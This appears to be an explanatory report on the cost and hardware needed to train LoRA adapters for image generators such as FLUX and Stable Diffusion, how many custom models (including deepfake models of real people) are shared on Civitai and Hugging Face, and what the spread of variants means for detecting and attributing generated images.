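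Lower precision then shrinks the frozen weights. In a 4-bit format each weight takes one of 16 values, which the program expands to 16 bits whenever a calculation needs it. The adapter stays at 16 bits so that rounding doesn't erase its small updates. This combination is usually called QLoRA. Hugging Face measured memory use of 26 GB with a 16-bit base and 9 GB with a 4-bit one. The weights alone took 24 GB and 6 GB, so everything else took only 2 or 3 GB. Hugging Face's tutorial names an RTX 4090 as the test card, which has 24 GB, so the 26 GB run presumably spilled into system memory or used a different card. To show that 4-bit storage does no harm, the tutorial offers sample pictures in the style of the painter Alphonse Mucha. They look convincing, but they don't include any from the same adapter trained on an unrounded base.

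Activations took so little room because the trainer recomputed most of them instead of storing them. This technique, gradient checkpointing, adds roughly one forward pass per step. Hugging Face notes that users with more than 16 GB can switch it off, which suggests that it saves up to about 7 GB in a run that needs 9 GB with it on. Those runs processed one picture at a time at 512 by 768 pixels. A 1,024 by 1,024 picture has 2.7 times as many pixels and needs about 2.7 times as much room for activations, so 9 GB probably won't be enough at full resolution with the same settings.

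Many guides also recommend an 8-bit version of Adam, which cuts the optimiser's memory by about 75%. This saves 72 GB when fully fine-tuning a 12-billion-parameter model, but only 28 MB for the rank-4 adapter. It would save nearly 4 GB for a very large adapter, such as the rank-128 one with 0.61 billion parameters in *One Image Is Enough*.

The text encoder can be as hard to fit in memory as the generator. According to RunComfy, FLUX.2 [dev] has a text encoder of about 24 billion parameters and a generator of 32 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the encoder takes about 48 GB and the generator 64 GB. Encoding the captions before training starts allows the encoder to be unloaded, which frees its 48 GB. Some trainers also keep part of the generator in system memory and copy it to the card a block at a time, which makes every step slower.

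Black Forest Labs says training an adapter takes at least 12 GB of memory for the smaller klein model and 22 GB for the larger, in each case 4 GB more than the generator's weights take up at two bytes per parameter. If the same is true of FLUX 3 Image Klein, whose weights Black Forest Labs puts at 11.2 GB, training an adapter for it would take about 15 GB, or about 10 GB with the weights stored at one byte per parameter. Generating images with it takes as little as 8 GB.

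The same arithmetic shows why LoRA let people train Stable Diffusion on ordinary gaming cards. The RTX 2080 Ti, released in 2018, has 11 GB of memory. Full fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 32-bit precision needs more than that, even before counting activations. With LoRA, the frozen U-Net takes 3.6 GB, which leaves more than 7 GB for everything else.

### How long a run takes

In 2022, DreamBooth took about five minutes to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre card. Black Forest Labs now says that full fine-tuning of its klein models takes days to weeks. Both figures are for training every weight, but DreamBooth ran about 1,000 steps on a handful of photographs, while the Black Forest Labs figure is for specialised domains such as medical imaging, which need far more data. Each step uses only one or a few pictures, so adding pictures doesn't lengthen a run unless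 the user also adds steps.

For FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, published times for training a LoRA run from three minutes to three hours. The official documentation says one to three hours on consumer cards. Batifol (2026), in *Fine-tune FLUX.2 [klein] with a LoRA under 60 minutes*, of Black Forest Labs, says about an hour on an RTX 4090, and a starter page from the same account, *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B*, gives 30 to 40 minutes for 1,800 steps. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, allows 15 to 45 minutes for its own example. Civitai gives only 3 to 10 minutes for 2,000 steps, probably because its servers use faster cards or its default run uses smaller pictures. Its numbers are also rough. For Qwen-Image, it lists 0.6 to 1.2 seconds per step, which works out at 20 to 40 minutes for 2,000 steps, but it gives 10 to 30 minutes for a typical run.

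*Deepfakes on Demand*, a study of downloadable models that depict real people, gives perhaps the most quoted requirements in its abstract: as few as 20 images, 24 GB of VRAM and 15 minutes. The 20 images come from creators' descriptions of their models, and guidance on Civitai likewise suggested 20 to 30 for FLUX. The descriptions of some of the most popular models cited around 200. The 24 GB and the 15 minutes come from a YouTube video. Hawkins and colleagues trained no models to obtain these figures, which come from different people who may have used different base models and settings.

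Even so, the numbers are not far off.

- **20 images** is more than DreamBooth's three to five and within the 15 to 40 that Batifol recommends for a style.
- **24 GB** is too high as a minimum. Hugging Face needed 9 GB for FLUX.1-dev, and the free T4 card on Google's Colab service could finish the same job in about four hours.
- **15 minutes** is optimistic for a home card. Hugging Face's run took 41 minutes for 700 steps, each averaging four pictures. At that speed, 15 minutes covers about 1,000 single pictures, or 50 passes over a set of 20. DreamBooth's 1,000 steps were enough for Stable Diffusion, but Black Forest Labs recommends 1,500 to 3,000 for klein, with the final training at 1,024 pixels or more.

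Hawkins and colleagues also conclude that a consumer-grade laptop with an internet connection is enough. This is true of hosted training, which needs only a browser, but doubtful for training on the laptop itself, because few laptops have 24 GB of VRAM.

### What the tools and services automate

People training at home mainly choose between scripts and programs with a graphical interface. Diffusers supplies example scripts, with the resolution, rank, learning rate and memory options set on the command line. AI Toolkit, an open-source trainer by a developer known as Ostris, offers the same settings through a web page. Both supported FLUX 3 Image Klein on the day of its release. NVIDIA's *Train a concept LoRA on FLUX.2 Klein with AI Toolkit* shows how to train several concepts at once and produce a file ready for ComfyUI, a popular program for generating pictures. People without a suitable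 card can rent one with AI Toolkit preinstalled. Batifol puts the rental for one run at about $0.50, the same as Civitai's price for the 4B model.

Civitai runs AI Toolkit on its own servers. The user uploads a zip file of pictures and picks a base model, and the service fills in the rest: 2,000 steps, a rank of 16 or 32, a learning rate, an optimiser and a schedule for saving checkpoints. By default it saves a version of the adapter every 200 steps, and it can generate sample pictures from each. It also checks the pictures and can reject a set. According to Civitai's *Recipes*, a user can resume training from an existing adapter. Users may not have to pay cash, since Civitai's *Submitting Work* says they can earn one kind of Buzz by being active on the site and spend it on anything that isn't sexually explicit.

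fal asks for even less, a set of pictures and an optional trigger word, the label that will call up the new subject or style. AWS packages training and generation as two ready-made jobs for a rented group of machines. Black Forest Labs accepts a finished klein adapter and serves it from its own computers, so the user needs no graphics card to generate pictures either.

With all of this, the user no longer has to install software or fit a model into memory. They still have to choose the pictures and pick the best version of the adapter, and those choices account for much of the difference between an adapter that works and a good one.

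### From a working adapter to a good one

The minimum needed to train a style adapter is very low. For fal's *Krea 2 Style LoRAs*, a collection of small style adapters, the trainer compared eight base models on one striped graphic style, using five pictures and 100 steps for each. At fal's price for Krea 2, 100 steps cost $0.28. fal describes the collection as spontaneous, offers to retrain broken or poor adapters, and invites others to continue with more pictures and steps. The comparison shows that five pictures can shift a model's style, but not that the result will hold up across many prompts.

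For better results, Black Forest Labs recommends training images of at least 1,024 pixels with varied angles, lighting and framing. It also recommends against repeating backgrounds, because the model would learn them as part of what the label means.

The advice to caption the surroundings and not the subject also applies to styles. In Batifol's pixel-art example, the captions mention the knight or the dragon but never "pixel art". Otherwise the model ties the look to those words and the trigger word alone won't produce it. However, captions should name any variation that the user wants to switch on and off later.

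Sources disagree on trigger words. Batifol recommends invented strings that mix letters and digits, because they can't be mistaken for real words. Ruiz and colleagues advised against such strings and used rare tokens instead. Neither compares the two in a controlled test. Newer base models have much stronger text encoders than those of 2022, so the choice may matter less now.

Guides also disagree on rank. RunComfy warns that ranks of 4 to 8 may barely affect FLUX.2 [dev], yet Hugging Face taught FLUX.1-dev a painter's style at rank 4. Civitai's default for klein is 32, but its sample request for the 4B model uses 2. Some of this disagreement reflects differences between base models, but a beginner can't easily tell which advice applies.

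The loss is a poor guide to when to stop training, so the decision takes judgement. The klein starter page warns that the loss keeps falling after the pictures have begun to get worse, and that the best version usually appears between steps 750 and 1,500 of a run of about 1,800 steps. In AInVFX's *From 20-year-old ink drawings to an AI short film*, an artist trained a Z-Image adapter on 73 ink drawings for about 3,800 steps and kept the version from step 1,520. By about step 2,700, prompts without the trigger word were also producing ink wash images, a form of the language drift that DreamBooth's second loss term was meant to prevent. About the last 60% of the run was wasted, but the earlier versions had been saved, so the artist didn't have to start again.

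When a whole run fails, Civitai's guides suggest more steps if the adapter is too weak, and a lower learning rate, fewer steps or a lower rank if it has memorised its training pictures. Evidence on how many attempts people need is anecdotal. Five attempts on FLUX.2 [klein] 4B cost only $2.50 at Civitai's default price. The time users spend preparing pictures, writing captions and comparing samples is a bigger burden than the money, and none of the quoted training times include it.

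### Who pays for the base model

The figures above exclude the most expensive step, training the base model, which its publisher has already paid for. *LLaDA-Image*, a 2026 description of an open image generator, reports a training pipeline of 220 million samples. A user with 20 pictures adds one for every 11 million samples used to train such a model. The publisher also paid for the computation and the failed experiments, and the text encoder usually comes free from another laboratory.

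Black Forest Labs publishes klein as a base version, which needs about 50 denoising steps per picture, and a faster version, which needs four. Batifol recommends training the adapter on the base version and then loading it into the fast one. In the company's tests, this usually gave better pictures as well. An adapter that cost $0.50 to train can thus use a speed-up that the user could hardly have afforded to develop. The licence may limit what the user does with the result, because the 4B model's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use but the 9B model's licence is non-commercial.

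## How many custom models are shared, and where

An adapter that costs 50 cents to train is worth making even if only one person ever uses it, so many custom models are probably never shared. Shared models are easier to count. People share them mainly on Civitai, which specialises in image generation, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of every kind.

### What an upload contains

Civitai opened in November 2022 and works much like a social network, with profiles, likes and comments. By November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Each model has its own page, where the uploader writes a title and description, names the base model, adds tags and usually lists the trigger words. Many of the example pictures on the page come with the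 prompt, the settings and the names of the models used, so a visitor can reproduce a picture and then vary the prompt.

LoRA files are usually in a format called safetensors, which has room for a text header alongside the weights. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), who work at the UK AI Security Institute on screening adapters for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), examined 63,288 image LoRAs on one large, unnamed hosting site to see how much uploaders reveal about ordinary models. The base model was clear for 98% of the adapters, but details of the training were often incomplete. About 21% of the adapters came from a training program that writes the learning rate, the optimiser and the use of captions and trigger words into the header. Another 45% came from a program that records only the base model, the length of training and one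 trigger word.

Of the adapters whose rank could be read, 47% had rank 16, 18% had rank 4, 15% had rank 32, and 7% had rank 64 or 128. Nearly two-thirds adapted both the attention and the feed-forward layers.

Shared models almost never come with their training images. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 models whose pages advertise content that at least one hosting site restricts, such as pornography or copyrighted characters. Only 26 had their training data listed in the field that Hugging Face provides for this, and the other sites have no such field.

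Some captions survive in the headers. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) identified the captioning software for about 11,000 of the 40,000 most downloaded models on Civitai. More than 70% of these had captions in the vocabulary of Danbooru, an anime picture site whose users label images with short tags, many of them sexual, and 14% had full-sentence captions, the main alternative. Even among models of real people, 42.6% included Danbooru tags. To get good results from such a model, a user has to write prompts in the same tags. The most common trigger among the models Wang and colleagues collected was "1girl".

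Visitors can try many of the models in Civitai's browser-based generator, without a download or a graphics card. In November 2026 Civitai added new models to the generator, along with a search based on what pictures contain, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026). To run a model on their own computer, people download the file, put it in a folder that a program such as ComfyUI reads, load a matching base model and type the trigger word.

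Each upload to Hugging Face is a repository, a folder of files with a description page. The site's documentation lists over a dozen software libraries that work with it, so programmers can fetch a model by name from their code. Hawkins and colleagues chose Civitai for their largest count partly because model creators can tag their uploads by subject in more detail there.

Smaller hosts include LiblibAI, SeaArt, TensorArt, Shakker and ModelScope, several of which copy models from Civitai. Wang and colleagues also found that two companies run 3,930 of the sampled models on their own servers, so developers can use these models in an app without downloading the files.

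### The totals

Published totals differ by a factor of almost a thousand, mostly because they count different things. The lowest is from *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection* (Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2024), which reported over 3,000 user-made variants of Stable Diffusion on Civitai and Hugging Face together. A study by Wei and colleagues from the same year, summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, covered 87,000 models on Civitai alone. *Stylus* (Luo, Wong and colleagues, 2024), cited by Hawkins and colleagues, found over 100,000 fine-tuned variants of Stable Diffusion on Civitai.

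Hugging Face has the highest total, with 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, according to *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), a summary of the company's own analysis. That figure covers all types of model, including language and speech models.

| Count | Date | Site | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3,000 | 2024 | Civitai and Hugging Face | User-made variants of Stable Diffusion | Abdullah and colleagues |
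| 87,000 | 2024 | Civitai | Models in the study | Wei and colleagues |
| Over 100,000 | 2024 | Civitai | Fine-tuned variants of Stable Diffusion | Luo and colleagues |
| 231,252 | 19 January 2025 | Civitai | 9,948 checkpoints and 221,304 adapters | Wagner and Cetinic |
| Over 50,000 | About January 2025 | Hugging Face | Text-to-image models | Hawkins and colleagues |
| 63,288 | 2026 | One unnamed site | A sample of image LoRAs | Africa and colleagues |
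| 23,947 | 31 May 2026 | Eight sites | Models advertised for restricted uses | Wang and colleagues |
| 2.96 million | August 2026 | Hugging Face | Public models of all kinds | *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* |

The gap between 3,000 and 87,000 in one year is too large for growth to explain. The smaller figure probably covers only complete checkpoints. Civitai had 9,948 of those by January 2025, so a count of 3,000 about a year earlier is plausible. If so, the 3,000 figure leaves out adapters, which make up more than nine-tenths of custom Stable Diffusion models.

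Wagner and Cetinic made the most complete count, using records they collected through Civitai's programming interface. Their paper gives a total of 232,164 items, of which 94.04%, or about 218,000, are adapters. Another count in the paper differs by about 3,000 adapters, perhaps because the site also hosts a few thousand add-ons of other kinds.

Only partial figures are available for Civitai in 2026. The site gained an average of about 9,000 models a month up to January 2025. At that pace, it would have passed 400,000 models by late 2026, before subtracting those that the site or its users deleted. This is a guess, and the deletions were large because Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025.

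Hugging Face has better totals but does not separate out image models. AI World (2025) reports that the site took over 1,000 days from March 2022 to reach its first million models and 335 days to add its second. Around January 2025, about 4% of its models were for text-to-image generation. If that share held, Hugging Face would have had about 120,000 such models in August 2026, including base models and plain copies of them. So Civitai probably still has several times as many custom image models, although Hugging Face is by far the larger site.

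Adapters outnumber checkpoints by a similar margin in the newer data, where 95% of the models that Wang and colleagues collected were LoRAs. Hugging Face was the exception among the eight sites, with checkpoints making up 37% of the models collected there.

The mix of base models varies much more between studies. *ImageGem* (2025), a dataset of pictures and LoRAs from Civitai, includes LoRAs for 37 kinds of base model as of March 2025. Stable Diffusion 1.5 accounted for 41% of the LoRAs, Pony, a popular descendant of Stable Diffusion XL, for 31%, Stable Diffusion XL itself for 12% and FLUX.1 for 9%. On the unnamed site that Africa and colleagues surveyed, FLUX accounted for 69%, Stable Diffusion XL and its descendants for 18.5% and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 4%. Newer base models became more popular in the year between the two studies, but the size of the difference suggests that the sites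 also attract different users.

In the sample of restricted models, 36% of those that named a base model build on Illustrious, another descendant of Stable Diffusion XL. The early Stable Diffusion versions and Pony account for about 22% each. In all three datasets, most adapters build on a few families of base model.

### What the models depict

In January 2025, 50.39% of the models on Civitai had the tag "character" and 32.18% had the tag "anime". A model can have many tags, so these shares overlap. The tag "woman" was on 29.2% of models. Of those, 21% also had the tag "sexy", compared with 1.3% of the adapters tagged "man".

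Fan-made versions of fictional characters are probably the largest single use. Wang and colleagues classed 38% of their sample as intellectual-property infringement, and two of the three oldest models they found, from October 2022, draw in the style of *Naruto* and *Pokémon*. They classed 76% as sexual content. Neither figure applies to the sites as a whole, because they searched for 99 keywords taken from the sites' own lists of restricted content, so models with innocent descriptions were mostly left out. They also counted a model if any of seven sites restricts its subject, even if its own host allows it.

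Many of the most downloaded adapters add no subject. EasyNegative, which had the most downloads in January 2025 (594,253), is a textual inversion that users put in the negative prompt, a list of things to avoid. In classifier-free guidance, the program then moves away from the estimate for that list instead of the estimate without any text. About ten of the 30 most downloaded adapters were textual inversions of this kind, meant to prevent misshapen hands or generally poor pictures. Textual inversion reproduces a subject less faithfully than LoRA or DreamBooth, but that does not matter for this use. Others in the top 30 add detail or change the contrast, and several of the rest are pornographic.

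The checkpoints show the same tendency. Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most popular ones with only the word "woman" and then only the word "man", using the same settings and starting noise. Most of the women were nude, and many of the men wore professional clothes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL showed a smaller difference. This is more an illustration than a measurement because there were so few pictures.

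Of about 40 million images that users have posted on Civitai, the share that Wagner and Cetinic count as "not safe for work" (NSFW) rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. They seem to include everything above Civitai's mildest rating, and the next rating covers revealing clothes and light gore. A narrower definition would give a lower share, but that share would probably still have risen.

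### Models of real people

In January 2025, 33,804 adapters on Civitai (15.27%) had the site's "person of interest" flag, which marks models that depict a real individual. Hawkins and colleagues counted models with the "Celebrity" tag, which creators choose themselves, and found 34,439 in data up to December 2024. The two counts are within 2% of each other, which supports the estimated scale. However, both rely on labels from the same site, so they could both miss models that uploaders disguised.

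The 34,439 models had been downloaded 14,908,183 times, about 430 times each on average. The 100 most popular, 0.3% of the models, accounted for 1.4 million downloads, nearly 10% of the total. Of those 100, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. The most common subjects were film and television performers (46), musicians (25), performers in adult films (14) and internet personalities (13).

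The "Celebrity" tag is misleading for some of the people depicted. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and smaller numbers had tags for YouTube, Twitch or TikTok. One person with both the Instagram and "Celebrity" tags had fewer than 10,000 followers. The tag "sexy" was on 14.5% of the models. Explicit tags were rare, at 0.2% for "nude" and 0.1% for "nsfw", but Civitai already prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so creators had a reason to omit explicit tags.

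At least 80% of the models were LoRAs, according to their tags. About half of the 2,804 uploaders (1,397) had shared only one such model, while one user had uploaded 975, nearly 3% of the total. Tips from other users came to about 1.5 million Buzz, or roughly $1,500, about four cents per model. Tips can't explain the activity, though some creators may earn more elsewhere.

Hawkins and colleagues then hand-labelled a smaller set of models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name, excluding copies of the base models and models with few downloads. On Civitai they kept only LoRAs.

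| | Hugging Face | Civitai | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion models examined | 3,872 | 7,119 | 10,991 |
| Depicting a real person | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) | 810 (7%) |
| FLUX models examined | 1,286 | 3,072 | 4,358 |
| Depicting a real person | 186 (14%) | 1,085 (35%) | 1,271 (29%) |

Of the 2,083 deepfake models (custom models made to depict an identifiable real person), 96% were of women. On Civitai, models of women received 98% of the downloads.

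The number of new "Celebrity" uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1, and reached almost 2,400 in December. The share of FLUX LoRAs in the labelled set that depicted real people grew to 44.3% by December. The FLUX deepfake models on Civitai had about 722,000 downloads by then, almost as many as the 759,000 for Stable Diffusion, whose models had been available for much longer.

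Hawkins and colleagues credit FLUX's transformer design, which they say makes customising with LoRA cheaper. That explanation is weak, because LoRA had worked on Stable Diffusion's U-Net since late 2022 and FLUX.1 needs more memory to train. FLUX's better pictures of people are a likelier reason. The hand-labelled comparison may also exaggerate the difference between the two families, because it covers only models with the base model in the name, and someone who remakes an old adapter for FLUX has a good reason to put "Flux" in the new title. But the August 2024 jump also appears in the "Celebrity" tag, which does not depend on names.

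Popular subjects have several models each, so the number of people depicted is smaller than the number of models. Wagner and Cetinic had three language models identify the person each flagged adapter depicted, and kept a case only if at least two agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender. That left 8,243 individuals. Acting was the most common profession for both sexes, with adult performance second among women. The method works only for people with a public record, so it would miss a model of somebody's classmate or colleague, and the true number must be higher.

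The counts are harder to interpret after Civitai's ban. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded over 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, where Hawkins and colleagues had found only 197 in their labelled set. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues found 935 models of real people across all eight sites. That is a small fraction of 34,439, but their search relied on ten keywords for this category and would probably miss a model whose page gives only a person's name. The ban clearly removed a lot from public view, but we can't tell how much from these counts.

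### What people pay others to make

Civitai's paid requests, called bounties, give some idea of what people wanted and could not find. A user describes a model or picture, attaches examples and offers Buzz, and others compete for the reward. Ghosh and colleagues collected all 4,847 requests that were public between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. Users had paid out on 84% of them.

Most of the requests (2,984, or 62%) were for LoRAs, and another 1,475 were for finished pictures. A LoRA can be reused to make any number of pictures. Rewards averaged $5.30 for ordinary requests and $6.00 for NSFW ones, and came to about $27,000 in total. Some requesters wrote in the comments that they would pay extra to several entrants, so the real sums were higher. The average reward for an ordinary request would cover ten training runs at Civitai's current price for its cheapest base models.

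By the site's own image ratings, 43% of the requests were NSFW. Including requests that asked for such content only in words raises the share to 48%. Fictional characters were the next largest theme, at 30%. The NSFW share rose over the period and passed half of weekly requests by September 2024.

These percentages depend on the definition of NSFW. Ghosh and colleagues counted a request as NSFW if at least one example picture was rated R or higher, and R covers partial nudity and graphic violence. Of the requests with pictures, OpenAI's automatic moderation tool flagged only 31% for sexual content, violence or self-harm. The two systems agreed on 77% of requests, and on 84% when R-rated pictures counted as safe.

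About 7% of requests (323) were for a model or picture of a real person. Women were the target in 289 of these and men in 31. Only 24 were openly NSFW. That 7% is lower than the 15% of adapters that depict real people, possibly because thousands of celebrity models were already free to download and Civitai stopped allowing such requests in August 2024, partway through the period. In four cases the requester claimed to be the person or the person's spouse, which other users could not check. The most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of the real-person requests, compared with 49% of the NSFW ones.

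### Copies, deletions and models no one sees

Copies inflate any total that covers more than one site. In Wang and colleagues' sample of 23,947 entries from eight sites, 41% were copies that a site had made of a model from somewhere else. One of the sites, an archive, held 8,318 entries, all from other hosts. Without the copies, about 14,200 entries remain, although some copies are now the only surviving version of a deleted model. Wang and colleagues also counted each version of a model separately, so a creator who improves an adapter five times adds five to the total.

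Four creators tried to counter the copying by pasting 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the descriptions of 12 models. The phrases make a copy easy to find with a search engine, and a site with strict moderation may delete the copy automatically.

Hugging Face's totals can also be too low, because the site counts repositories and one repository can hold thousands of adapters. Wang and colleagues traced the archive's files to 942 Hugging Face repositories, and about a third of those held over 100 model files each. Two of the repositories contained the same 9,982 files. The site counts them as two models, although together they hold 19,964 files and at most 9,982 different adapters.

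Uploaders choose the tags, so they can be inaccurate. The "celebrity" tag may include a few fictional characters and miss people whose models lack it. Wagner and Cetinic suspect that creators often add popular tags such as "girl" to attract more visitors. They noticed "female" on adapters that only change the drawing style.

Downloads are an even rougher guide to use. Someone may download 50 adapters and try two, or use a single one every day for a year. Pictures made with Civitai's own generator need no download. Hawkins and colleagues could not compare the sites directly because Hugging Face's public figures cover the past month, while Civitai's cover all downloads since a model was uploaded. According to Hugging Face (2026), automated systems also inflate the downloads of small models. Models in the archive average 23,023 downloads each, against 1,549 on Civitai, where most of them come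 from. That gap probably has more to do with how the sites keep records than with popularity.

Most shared models get little use. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and the top 200 models, 0.01% of the site, account for 49.6% of all downloads. Most of these are presumably not image generators, but the "Celebrity" downloads on Civitai were also concentrated. A count of models is therefore a much better guide to what is available than to which generators produced the pictures in circulation.

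Every count covers only the models that were online on one day, which affects the trends as well as the totals. If creators or moderators removed many of the early models before Hawkins and colleagues collected their data, the monthly chart would understate uploads in 2023 and overstate the later growth. A deleted model may still be in use, because the site cannot remove it from the computers of people who already have it. Of the models Wang and colleagues found, 12% were gone from their original site but still available through the archive.

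The number of private models is the largest unknown. Some are adapters for a family dog, a company's product line or an illustrator's own style, and people keep others private because they would break a site's rules. The studies above don't cover them, and the ratio of private to public models could be small or enormous. Companies that train adapters for customers, such as Civitai and fal, could provide a lower bound by reporting how many they train, though this would leave out models that people train at home.

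## How many generators one person can run

Anyone with a suitable graphics card can download hundreds of adapters in an afternoon and load them one after another into the same base model. Abdullah and colleagues treated this as a security problem in 2024. They argue that cheap customisation lets an attacker create many generators, which gives detectors much more to cope with. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

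1. Capable base models are public, and nobody can recall them.
2. Each new variant costs little.
3. Variants differ enough that a detector trained on some of them misses others.
4. Defenders cannot gather examples from every variant in time.

If all four claims hold, cheap customisation enlarges both the set of generators that a malicious actor can use and the set that a detector must handle. The evidence on the supply of public base models and cheap variants is good, but the claims about detectors need tests on images from custom models. Counting variants can also mislead, because a person can have thousands that a detector can't tell apart.

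### Public base models

Almost certainly nobody can recall a base model, because adapters keep working as long as one copy of the model survives. Removal has failed even for much less popular files, such as the models of real people that Civitai banned and users re-uploaded to Hugging Face.

This applies only to models already released, though. If publishers stopped releasing weights, public models would gradually fall behind hosted ones. In late 2026, Black Forest Labs and Alibaba were still publishing new open models.

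ALBarqawi, Nazzal and colleagues (2025) argue in *ViGText* that public weights help defenders as well as attackers. LoRA lets attackers with little computing power make variants of Stable Diffusion, but it changes only some of the base model's layers, and defenders can download the same base model. They therefore expect the variants to keep traits of the base model that a detector can learn without training on every variant. If they are right, the number of variants matters much less for detection than the number of base models.

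### The cost of one more variant

A hosted service will train an adapter for as little as $0.50, and downloading someone else's is free. The training can be very short. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026), which tests ways to shield pictures from this kind of training, used four pictures, a rank-4 adapter and 300 steps for each custom model.

Someone who only wants a generator that differs from the last one can also skip most of the work needed to produce a faithful likeness, as long as the images still look real.

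Users have moved towards adapters over time. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, mapped how about 63,000 models on Hugging Face descend from one another. Adapters made up only around half of the Stable Diffusion 1.4 variants, but their share rose in later families and they dominate among FLUX variants. The map leaves out most models on the site because fewer than 30% name their parent.

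The next table applies to image models the storage calculation that Hu and colleagues did for GPT-3, where 100 adapted versions needed about a hundredth of the space of 100 full copies. It includes only the denoising network, at two bytes per parameter, because all the variants can share one text encoder and one image decoder. The adapter sizes are those already given, except for 200 MB, which is the top of the range that Black Forest Labs gives for its klein models.

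| Base model | Base weights | One adapter | Base plus 100 adapters | 100 full copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.8 GB | 6 MB | 2.4 GB | 180 GB |
| FLUX.1-dev | 24 GB | 9 MB | 24.9 GB | 2.4 TB |
| FLUX.1-dev | 24 GB | 200 MB | 44 GB | 2.4 TB |
| Stable Diffusion XL, rank 512 | 5.2 GB | 2.8 GB | 285 GB | 520 GB |

With small adapters, the saving for FLUX.1-dev is nearly a hundredfold, about the same as for GPT-3, but with rank-512 adapters it is less than twofold.

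Disk space was never much of an obstacle, since a single hard drive can hold 2.4 TB. The saving in loading time matters more, because a program that keeps the base model in memory has to swap only the adapter. A full copy of FLUX.1-dev takes 12 seconds to load from a drive that reads 2 GB per second, while a 9 MB adapter takes about 5 milliseconds. Swapping doesn't speed up image generation itself, so a person with one graphics card produces roughly as many pictures from a hundred generators as from one.

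### What counts as a separate generator

If every distinct set of weights counts as a generator, the total quickly becomes absurdly large. Ten adapters for one base model, used alone or up to three at a time, give 10 single adapters, 45 pairs and 120 triples, or 175 combinations. If each adapter can also run at any of ten strengths, from 0.1 to 1.0, a single adapter gives 10 sets of weights, a pair gives 100 and a triple gives 1,000.

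| What to count | Total for ten adapters on one base model |
|---|---|
| Base models | 1 |
| Files | 11 |
| Combinations of up to three adapters, at full strength | 175 |
| The same combinations, with ten strengths per adapter | 124,600 |

Many of the 175 would be near-duplicates, because each triple shares two adapters with 21 other triples. Others would be poor, because adapters can interfere with one another. To find out which ones work, a person would have to look at samples from each. Ten samples per combination make 1,750 pictures, which would take up to 15 hours to generate on an RTX 3090 at the speed reported for Qwen-Image 2.1.

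Few people seem to publish merged image models. Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. That figure is weak evidence about private use, however, because people can load two adapters together without uploading the result.

The opposite way of counting treats a base model and everything fine-tuned from it as one lineage. *CSF* (2026), which describes a method for checking whether a deployed model derives from a restricted one, defines a lineage this way. The definition suits a company that wants to enforce a licence, and it puts all 124,600 settings in one lineage.

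The sensible test for detection is whether a detector trained on images from one set of weights does noticeably worse on images from another. Nobody has run that test across a large collection of adapters and blends. The closest evidence is about attribution, which means identifying the source of a picture already known to be generated.

In *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave a generator's pictures to a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. They averaged the network's internal features over a set of pictures, kept the directions that best separate known generators, and called the result a fingerprint. They then matched each set to the base model with the nearest fingerprint. The table shows how often sets of 16 pictures still matched their own base model after various changes.

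| Change | Base model | Sets that still matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Different sampler settings, same weights | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 100% |
| Speed-up LoRA added | FLUX.1-dev | 90% |
| Blend with 25% DreamShaper 8 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 100% |
| Blend with 50% DreamShaper 8 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 97% |
| Blend with 75% DreamShaper 8 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69% |
| Light fine-tune (DreamShaper XL) | Stable Diffusion XL | 100% |
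| Heavy anime fine-tune (Anything v5) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1% |
| Heavy anime fine-tune (Animagine XL 3.1) | Stable Diffusion XL | 0% |
| Pictures at 512 pixels, same weights | Stable Diffusion XL | 0% |
| Decoder from Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0% |

The blends also test strength settings, because blending 25% of a fine-tuned model into its base gives W_0 + 0.25 · ΔW, the same formula as an adapter at strength 0.25. With 25%, 50% and 75% of DreamShaper 8 (a popular fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5) blended in, the fingerprint moved 14%, 29% and 47% of the way from the base model's to DreamShaper 8's. Two neighbouring positions on a strength slider are therefore probably the same generator for any practical purpose, and almost all of the 124,600 figure comes from counting such near-duplicates.

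The last two rows of the table involve no training, yet changing the picture size or swapping the decoder moved the fingerprint further than many custom models did. Decoders also explain part of the effect of heavy fine-tuning. Openjourney, a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that comes with a different decoder, never matched its base model. With the original decoder put back, it matched in all 24 sets.

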